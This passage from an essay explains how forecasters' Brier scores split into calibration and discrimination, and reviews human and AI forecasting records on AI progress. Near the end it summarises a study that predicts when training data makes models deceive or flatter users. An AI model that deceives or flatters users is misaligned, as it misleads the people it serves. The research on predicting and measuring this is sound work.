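If people can update their forecasts, long questions will dominate the score unless the analyst adjusts for it. In the IARPA tournament, competitors gave a new forecast every day, and some questions were open for a week while others lasted for months. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions, so that each question counted equally. Merkle and Hartman adapted Murphy's formula to weighted scores by replacing each group's share of the forecasts with its share of the total weight. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* weights each forecast by the inverse of the number of forecasts on that question, in a set where some questions ran up to 40 times longer than others and attracted up to 20 times as many forecasts.

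### Mixed base rates

Suppose a tournament has 100 questions. Fifty are about whether AI systems will reach certain benchmark scores, and 40 of those resolve yes. The other 50 are about catastrophes, and one resolves yes. Forecaster C knows only these two base rates, so C gives 80% to every benchmark question and 2% to every catastrophe question.

| C's record | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
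|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 0 | 0.152 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
| Benchmark questions only | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Catastrophe questions only | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The overall base rate is 41%, and both groups are 39 percentage points away from it, so discrimination is 0.39² = 0.152. That is 63% of the maximum possible on these questions, and more than three times forecaster A's 0.042. But C can't distinguish one benchmark from another or one catastrophe from another. C's AUC is also high despite this, at 0.90, because most pairs of an event and a non-event consist of a benchmark question and a catastrophe question.

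Meteorologists have the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, point out that many common scores assume the event is about equally frequent in all the samples. They made forecasts for two places by drawing at random from each place's usual weather, so the forecasts contained no information about any particular day. The pooled scores still showed skill, and the apparent skill increased as the two climates grew further apart. In a conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, they call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data is absent from the separate groups.

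Scoring all the questions together can also hide real skill. Forecaster D makes the same forecasts as C on catastrophe questions but knows something about benchmarks. D gives 95% to 20 benchmark questions, of which 19 resolve yes, and 70% to the other 30, of which 21 resolve yes. On benchmark questions, D's discrimination is 0.015 and C's is zero. On all 100 questions, D's is 0.160 and C's is 0.152, so they look almost equally good.

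Another of Hamill and Juras's examples shows that pooled scores can give too much weight to the samples with the most uncertain outcomes. This happens to C, whose benchmark questions contribute 0.080 of the Brier score of 0.090, even though catastrophes are half of the questions.

The remedy is to decompose the score separately for each category, then average the results if a single figure is necessary. If the discrimination term falls sharply, it mostly reflected differences in base rates between categories. Alternatively, the analyst can use Siegert's version of the formula and replace the overall base rate with each category's own as the standard of comparison, which gives C no credit. Merkle and Hartman's averaging over labels won't help, because C's advantage doesn't depend on which answer counts as "yes". If the analyst reversed the wording of half the questions at random, C's discrimination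 would still be about 0.16.

C knows that catastrophes are rarer than benchmark records. This is useful, and a forecaster who didn't know it would be a poor guide. But almost everyone knows it, so it isn't a reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

### How much discrimination luck can produce

In a short record, some groups of forecasts will contain more events than others by chance, and those differences add to the discrimination term. For example, a forecaster with no skill might answer 38 questions, the number that had settled in one tournament on existential risk. The forecasts fall into ten groups, and events have a 20% chance of happening in every group.

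If a group has n questions, its observed frequency varies around 20% with a variance of 0.16/n. Murphy's formula gives the group a weight of n/38, so each group contributes 0.16/38 on average, whatever its size, and ten groups contribute 10 × 0.16/38 = 0.042. The formula measures gaps from the base rate in the record, not from the true 20%, which lowers the average total by 0.16/38. Someone who knows nothing would therefore average 9 × 0.16/38 = 0.038, close to A's 0.042.

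Roughly one unskilled forecaster in twenty would show a discrimination of 0.071 or more by luck, according to a standard approximation (the chi-squared distribution). In a tournament with 200 unskilled participants, about ten would do so, and they would be at the top of the table.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) worked out the direction of the errors in general. The usual calculation overestimates miscalibration, because even perfect probabilities won't match the frequencies in a small sample. It underestimates uncertainty, and it can err in either direction on discrimination. In the example, luck adds 0.042 to miscalibration and 0.038 to discrimination, and subtracts 0.004 from uncertainty. These errors cancel, so the Brier score itself is right on average.

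Ferro and Fricker proved that no method of splitting the score removes the bias entirely, but they proposed a correction that reduces it. The analyst first estimates how much of the variation between groups is noise:

noise = (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

She subtracts this from both the miscalibration and discrimination terms. Then she adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both the discrimination and uncertainty terms. Here are the results for the two forecasters with 100 questions each:

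| Forecaster | Miscalibration, uncorrected | Miscalibration, corrected | Discrimination, uncorrected | Discrimination, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| B | 0 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The correction is small because each forecaster has 100 questions in only two groups. It makes B's miscalibration slightly negative because B's frequencies matched the forecasts exactly, which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely manage on 100 questions. B's miscalibration is best read as indistinguishable from zero. The correction also needs at least two questions in every group, which may not be the case when 38 questions are split into ten groups.

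Bröcker reached a similar conclusion about recalibrating forecasters. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the usual calculation is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve, and gives better estimators for the Brier score and a logarithmic score. Recalibration in hindsight lowered A's Brier score to 0.118. With errors in the two measured frequencies taken into account, A's score on new questions of the same kind would be about 0.124. That is still far better than B's 0.150, so there is still good reason to listen to A.

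Using fewer groups also reduces the noise. With three groups, the unskilled forecaster would have an average discrimination of 0.008 instead of 0.038, although merging groups can discard real discrimination. Grouping affects miscalibration too. In the disease forecasting study, the crowd's miscalibration was 0.0043 when the analysts grouped forecasts to the nearest 1% and 0.0015 when they grouped them in steps of 5%. Part of that difference is probably noise in the smaller groups, and part may be real errors that cancelled out in the larger ones.

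A shuffling test works for short records. The analyst keeps the forecasts fixed, randomly reassigns the outcomes among the questions, and recalculates discrimination. She repeats this several thousand times to see how often chance alone produces discrimination at least as high as the real record's. She must choose the groups by the same rule every time. If she shuffles outcomes only within each category, the test also accounts for base rates that differ between categories. C's discrimination would then be 0.152 in every shuffle, the same as in the real record, so C would show no evidence of skill beyond knowing the categories.

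For longer records there are formulas for the margin of error. Siegert, in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, derived approximate sampling variances for all three terms, with and without a bias correction. These apply to one forecaster at a time, but someone choosing between two needs to know whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, provide the first tests for this. They recalibrate by fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. A line requires only two estimates, so it is less likely to fit noise than a method with many groups. They then work out how much the terms would vary from sample to sample and test whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination.

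Dimitriadis and Puke applied the tests to forecasts of US inflation by professional forecasters and by consumers. The professionals had better average scores, but the difference was typically not statistically significant. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better. A test of the total score did not detect this because it combined the real difference in discrimination with noise from calibration.

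Their financial example shows the risk of choosing forecasters by calibration alone. They compared two models that forecast how much a stock index future would fluctuate each day from 2008 to 2022. Only one model used price movements within the day.

| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Overall score (lower is better) | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With price movements within the day | 0.034 | 6.732 | 1.775 | Fails (p = 0.001) |
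| Without them | 0.000 | 5.951 | 2.522 | Passes (p = 0.991) |

The model with more information was a much better forecaster, but it failed the calibration test while the other passed. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that bank regulators, who rely heavily on calibration tests, risk rejecting good models and accepting poor ones.

These methods may be less useful for AI forecasters. They rely on approximations that need a long record to be accurate, and they assume that forecasts and outcomes behave in much the same way throughout. A few dozen questions about a fast-changing technology meet neither condition, so the shuffling test is probably the better tool for now.

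### Questions that move together

The calculations for 38 questions assumed that the outcomes were independent, but outcomes of questions about AI often aren't. If models improve quickly in a given year, they are likely to pass thresholds in mathematics, coding and biology together, and if progress stalls they may miss all three. Ten benchmark questions that depend on one trend therefore provide little more evidence about a forecaster's skill than one question.

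Suppose an optimist gives 80% to each of ten benchmark questions, a pessimist gives 30% to each, and all ten turn out yes. If the questions were independent, the optimist gave this result a probability of 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, and the pessimist 0.3¹⁰, about 0.0006%, so the evidence favours the optimist by about 18,000 to 1. If one trend decided all ten, the forecasters effectively made one prediction each, at 80% and 30%, and the evidence favours the optimist by less than 3 to 1. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.49 in both cases.

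Most cases lie in between. A common rule of thumb is that n questions with a correlation of r between each pair contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and 50 questions with a weak correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to fewer than five. The result is a rough guide, because the correlation won't be exactly the same for every pair and nobody knows the right value in advance.

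Correlation between questions also increases the discrimination that forecasters can show by luck. If the 38 questions had been 19 pairs, and the two questions in each pair had always settled the same way and received the same forecast, the average discrimination of a forecaster with no skill would have doubled from 0.038 to 0.076.

A person who updates a forecast on one question daily for six months makes about 180 forecasts, but they are all scored against the same outcome. Weighting by question, as in the IARPA tournament, stops that question from dominating the score, but the question still has only one outcome. Betting sites have a related problem when they list several contracts on one event, such as one for each candidate in an election, because one candidate's victory settles them all.

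An analyst can start by sorting the questions into clusters by what they depended on, such as benchmark scores, investment, regulation and incidents of harm. She should then report the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Leaving out one cluster at a time and repeating the calculation shows whether the forecaster's advantage came from one fortunate call. If the advantage disappears without the benchmark cluster, the forecaster was right about the pace of AI progress but has not been shown to be better in general. The shuffling test should move whole clusters, because shuffling individual questions would break the correlation within clusters and understate how much of the advantage luck could explain. With only four or five clusters, there are few ways to shuffle them, and no test will give a confident answer.

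Organisers can do more than analysts. They could ask fewer questions about the general trend and more about differences from it, such as which of two benchmarks will improve faster. Being generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI would give a forecaster no built-in advantage on that question.

### Errors that cancel out

The analyst can also be wrong to take a forecaster's probabilities at face value when the miscalibration term is close to zero, because errors in opposite directions on different subjects can cancel out. Recalibrated A, for example, was perfectly calibrated overall but gave 45% both to cyberattacks, most of which happened, and to new laws, most of which didn't.

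Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues found this pattern in real forecasts, in a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026. They examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and play money on Manifold. The data cover ten years, twelve subject areas and periods ranging from hours to years.

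The study's abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but mentions systematic over- and underestimation "in highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms put the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology too high, and the chances of events in elections too low. Many AI-risk questions are close to the first three areas, so the overall result is less reliable for those questions.

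The abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, describes calibration as persisting "across platforms and domains despite systematic biases", and suggests that people can know the future, in a statistical sense, earlier and more broadly than they often assume. The published version's abstract is more cautious, referring to "many domains" and giving the biases more prominence.

NEWSru.co.il reports that the study also found the platforms were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, before most of the relevant information had appeared. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because they got better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. So a forecaster who answers late will tend to have a higher discrimination term than an equally skilled one who answers early, though their calibration may look the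 same.

These results are about crowds, and an individual expert may have different biases or none. They also cover technology as a whole, including rocket launches and new phones as well as AI. The platforms could overestimate technology on average and still underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, in which case the average would hide the bias on AI. An analyst can catch this by checking calibration separately for each subject, and could in principle keep dividing subjects into narrower ones.

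In practice the analyst has too few questions to divide by subject. Gilead and colleagues could divide a million forecasts twelve ways and still have large samples, but dividing 38 questions into four subjects leaves nine or ten in each. Even if she used only two groups of forecasts per subject, a forecaster with no skill and a 20% base rate would show an average discrimination of about 0.017 in each subject, which is more than B's real 0.010. If she looked through enough subjects, she would also probably find one in which the forecaster seemed badly biased. It is safer to choose a few broad subjects before looking at the outcomes, and to treat any surprising result as a guess to test on the next set of questions.

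## What the records of AI forecasters show

Most AI forecasts that have resolved were too low. Benchmark scores and company revenues rose faster than most forecasters expected, and AI solved a famous mathematics problem decades before the typical researcher predicted. These results are evidence about calibration, but they provide much less evidence about discrimination because so many of the resolved questions turned out the same way.

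### Tetlock's political experts

Researchers scored experts on calibration and discrimination long before they scored AI forecasters. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock asked 284 people who professionally advised or commented on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, and collected their answers for about two decades. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

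Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, scored calibration and discrimination separately. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field, and simple rules that extended past trends did at least as well as either group. Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, did better on both measures than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea. Experts whom the media sought out were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

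AI forecasters have no record comparable to the tens of thousands of probabilities Tetlock studied. The human records on AI each cover between a handful and about 150 settled questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions is associated with particular beliefs about long-run risks. The 169 participants went through four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

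Sources differ on the size of the two groups. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's full report counts 80 experts (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters. The full report is more likely to be right because it itemises the experts by field.

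By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. The public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

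However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

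These results measure overall accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination. Two groups with nearly the same score may still have different strengths, as Ann and Ben did.

The results on the four AI questions were very different from the overall result. Three questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

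| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four. This is evidence that both groups were poorly calibrated, and it is stronger evidence against the superforecasters. It is not evidence about discrimination, because testing whether forecasters can separate events from non-events requires some of each, and this set contains only events.

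The results on climate questions are a reason not to credit the domain experts with too much insight into AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The domain experts on these questions were climate specialists, not AI specialists. Both groups of specialists expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If experts generally expect their own field to move quickly, the AI specialists' smaller errors are weak evidence that they understood AI better.

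The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave a 9% chance.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030. He joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025, so he scored his own forecasts and other people's. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer monthly surveys.

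| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
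| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: median date about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the others missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters' 2030 forecasts for the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro started at 60%.

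The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

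Todd's ranking follows how quickly each group expected AI to progress, with superforecasters and the public the slowest, AI experts somewhat better and company leaders slightly too fast. When progress on every question is faster than forecasters expected, those who gave the highest numbers score best, whether or not they knew which benchmark would rise most. So the ranking mostly reflects calibration.

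Todd's review contains one sign of discrimination. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. They predicted that benchmarks would move before the economy did, even though their benchmark forecasts were too low. But like forecaster C's knowledge of base rates, this ability is too widely shared to help in choosing among them.

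Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise linearly, but a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### When company leaders say six months

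Todd also suggests a way to use company leaders' predictions. He writes that anyone who had assumed that what leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. If this rule works, listeners can recalibrate the predictions by hand, stretching the dates to correct for bias while still using the information the predictions contain.

But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the outcomes. It also allows anything from no correction to a threefold one, so it would fit many different histories. A proper test would have to include the dated claims that had still not come true after 18 months.

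A rule could pass even if leaders cannot discriminate. Suppose leaders name ten milestones and nine arrive within 18 months. If nine out of ten milestones that no leader mentioned also arrived in that time, the leaders' discrimination would be zero, and a listener could have done as well by expecting all 20 within 18 months. If only four of the unmentioned ten arrived, the leaders' discrimination would be 0.0625, more than a quarter of the maximum possible on those 20 questions. Leaders might do well on such a test, since they see models before the public does.

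Somebody could test the rule from now on by writing it down with probabilities attached, such as 20% within six months and 90% within 18, and scoring it on new claims. They would also need to revise it if the pace of progress changed. In a slowdown, something the same leader predicts within six months might take three years.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, needs a smaller correction. Todd cites the project's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so something it placed ten months ahead would have taken 11 to 14 months. The scenario describes the course of events the project considered most likely, which was faster than its median forecast, so a calibrated forecaster would expect reality to lag somewhat behind it. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,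 when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### A survey that came close

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey whose respondents mostly didn't underestimate how fast AI would advance. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for general readers, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. They tended to be early in their AI careers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

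Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. This allows a direct check of calibration, since about 80% of the ranges should contain the true value if respondents are well calibrated.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
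| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the figure for intervals in that row may be based on the lower number.

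The five benchmarks average 81%, which is almost perfect but less impressive than it sounds. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and the nearly 700 benchmark intervals were all about the same five outcomes, so one different result in 2025 could have moved the average a long way. The FrontierMath median was close partly because errors cancelled. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered later were about 10% too high.

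The survey offers a small test of discrimination, which is whether respondents knew which benchmarks would improve most. The result depends on which starting scores are used. Measured from the scores before o3, the median forecasts ranked FrontierMath first for improvement and Cybench last among the four benchmarks scored in percentages. OSWorld and Cybench improved most, and the correlation between the forecast and actual rankings is zero. Measured from the scores after o3, the forecasts correctly ranked OSWorld first and Cybench second, and the correlation is 0.8. Four benchmarks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

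Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so this record gives no reason to prefer one group to the other.

The contrast with Todd's results has much to do with who answered. Early in 2025, the survey's median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. In August, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most LEAP panellists expected less. The survey's respondents, who followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it, were better calibrated on benchmarks than LEAP's panel of experts and superforecasters, but their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half.

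### Could the underestimates be bad luck?

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. But he also reports that some experts see no problem, since good forecasters can have a run of results that all fall on one side of their forecasts.

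The tournament results give a rough idea of how unlucky a well-calibrated group would have to be to do as badly as the forecasters did. If the figures for the four AI outcomes are the probabilities of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and they average 50% in the long run. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the domain experts did, about one time in 25. If a single trend drove all four, they count as one draw, and the chances rise to about one in ten and one in four. Bad luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for the domain experts' average but a strained one for the superforecasters'.

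Repeated misses are harder to attribute to luck, because forecasters can learn from each one. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in forecasting AI benchmark results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and had given very low probability to scores as high as those achieved on the MATH benchmark. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind were the furthest off. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were again too low.

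A calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time, so it would be too low in both of Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and LEAP about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the periods overlap. Some records show no such bias, including the AI Digest survey's on benchmarks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had the pace "just right". Superforecasters have probably been biased on AI benchmarks, but the evidence that AI specialists have been biased is weaker.

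### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary matters, such as elections and economic figures, about as well as the best people do. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

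The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) announced that leading models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new models with superforecasters' answers from a single exercise in 2024, and accounts for the gap with a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here too, but the objection is fair. ForecastBench leaves open how today's superforecasters would do, a problem Wilson's comparison avoids by scoring both sides in the same season.

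Parity on ForecastBench may also be easier to reach than it sounds, because some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasters receive the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters, human and AI. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it, though the superforecasters' median and one AI system came close. A forecaster who copies the price gets the market's calibration and discrimination without improving either.

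*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports miscalibration and discrimination separately for several AI models on general questions. The better models tend to do better on both, which suggests that AI forecasters are improving at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, as well as at calibration.

AI forecasters, however, have been as slow as human ones to anticipate AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months. A single event that was given a 5% chance is weak evidence of miscalibration, but it fits the pattern in Todd's review.

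The institute has also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Many questions about AI risk take this form, such as how much a new regulation would reduce the risk. The test dates from about a year before Alexander's article, and the experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because researchers can observe what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

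### Questions closer to harm

Few settled questions concern dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. The AI Digest survey included four questions on these topics, about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models in 2025. Respondents' median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It removed the fourth category, persuasion, so that question never settled.

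The average forecast for the three events was 52%, which was too low because all three happened. Discrimination can't be measured from these forecasts, since that would also require events that didn't happen. Respondents were furthest off on weapons, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to their doubts that a model could help people without expertise make such weapons. Epoch AI also cites a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biology. Among forecasts whose outcomes are known, those in this study are about the closest to catastrophe, but they concern what AI can do, not whether anyone will use it in an attack.

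In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that good forecasting records on AI come mainly from technical questions. Her example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents, and how large the largest training run in 2024 would be. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not hold up. Nardo thinks politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI goes, so forecasters' technical records will become less useful. Kokotajlo's essay is a narrative without probabilities, so an analyst can count its correct predictions but cannot decompose a score into calibration and discrimination.

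A much larger set of questions close to harm comes from experiments. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked AI systems to predict whether training a model on a given dataset would make it behave worse, for example by deceiving or flattering users. The researchers then trained the models and measured each type of bad behaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions. This produced more than 5,000 forecasting questions on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of behaviour. The test used datasets and models that the forecasting methods had not seen, and the behaviour got significantly worse in about 22% of cases.

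Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUCs ranging from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.65. Similar systems now rival top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Recalibration could not fix the poor results here because the problem was discrimination.

Chen and colleagues did better by breaking the problem up. One AI system read the dataset and another rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often that behaviour had emerged in other experiments and how often the model already showed it. The AUC rose to 0.80 and the Brier score was 0.134. Always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.172, so this forecaster's discrimination term exceeds its miscalibration term by about 0.038.

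Part of the gain may come from knowing that some kinds of bad behaviour are more common than others, as with forecaster C. The multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a model does in open conversation. Removing suspicious training data with the study's method usually improved the models' multiple-choice results, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Even so, unlike the human records, the study reports a measure of discrimination on questions about unsafe AI, with enough events and non-events to make the measure meaningful.

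### No decomposition for AI questions

No published study appears to split human forecasters' scores on AI questions into miscalibration and discrimination. The closest analyses use Metaculus questions and focus on calibration.

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus compared these scores with the 0.25 that always saying 50% would get, and concluded that the site did much better than chance. But if 30% of the questions had turned out yes, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the record is compatible with good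 calibration, but 64 questions are too few to confirm it.

An earlier study, *An Examination of Metaculus' Resolved AI Predictions* (2021), found that forecasters had been too confident on one set of the site's AI questions and were surprised in both directions. Widening the forecasts would fix this calibration error without requiring any view on whether AI is moving faster than people think.

The most informative of these analyses, Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), divides the questions by subject. It covers 69 settled questions from a set of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and that these errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Raising every AI forecast in response to Todd's review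 would therefore have made the forecasts of computing power and papers worse.

Prieto doubts that some of those other measures are very informative about AI. One tracked a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which researchers use mainly for simulations. Most of the questions settled before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. Despite prize money, the crowd's average logarithmic score on them was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on the site's other numerical questions (higher is better). Prieto found no sign that the crowd did worse on questions with a longer wait between forecast and outcome.

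Metaculus makes its forecasts available to other programs, so an analyst could do the missing decomposition for the yes-or-no questions. She would need to choose the groups in advance and analyze each subject separately. With five groups, 64 questions and a base rate of 30%, a forecaster with no skill would have an average discrimination term of about 0.013 by luck, so only a term well above that would be evidence that the crowd can separate likely AI events from unlikely ones.

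## Deciding how far to defer to a miscalibrated forecaster

Many people who forecast AI have erred in a consistent direction, mostly by expecting too little progress. Someone who knows that a forecaster's numbers are off can ignore them, adopt them anyway, or adjust them based on the forecaster's record. Adjusting them is usually best, provided that the record is long enough to show how past forecasts compared with outcomes and that the new questions resemble the old ones.

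### Adopting a number or learning from it

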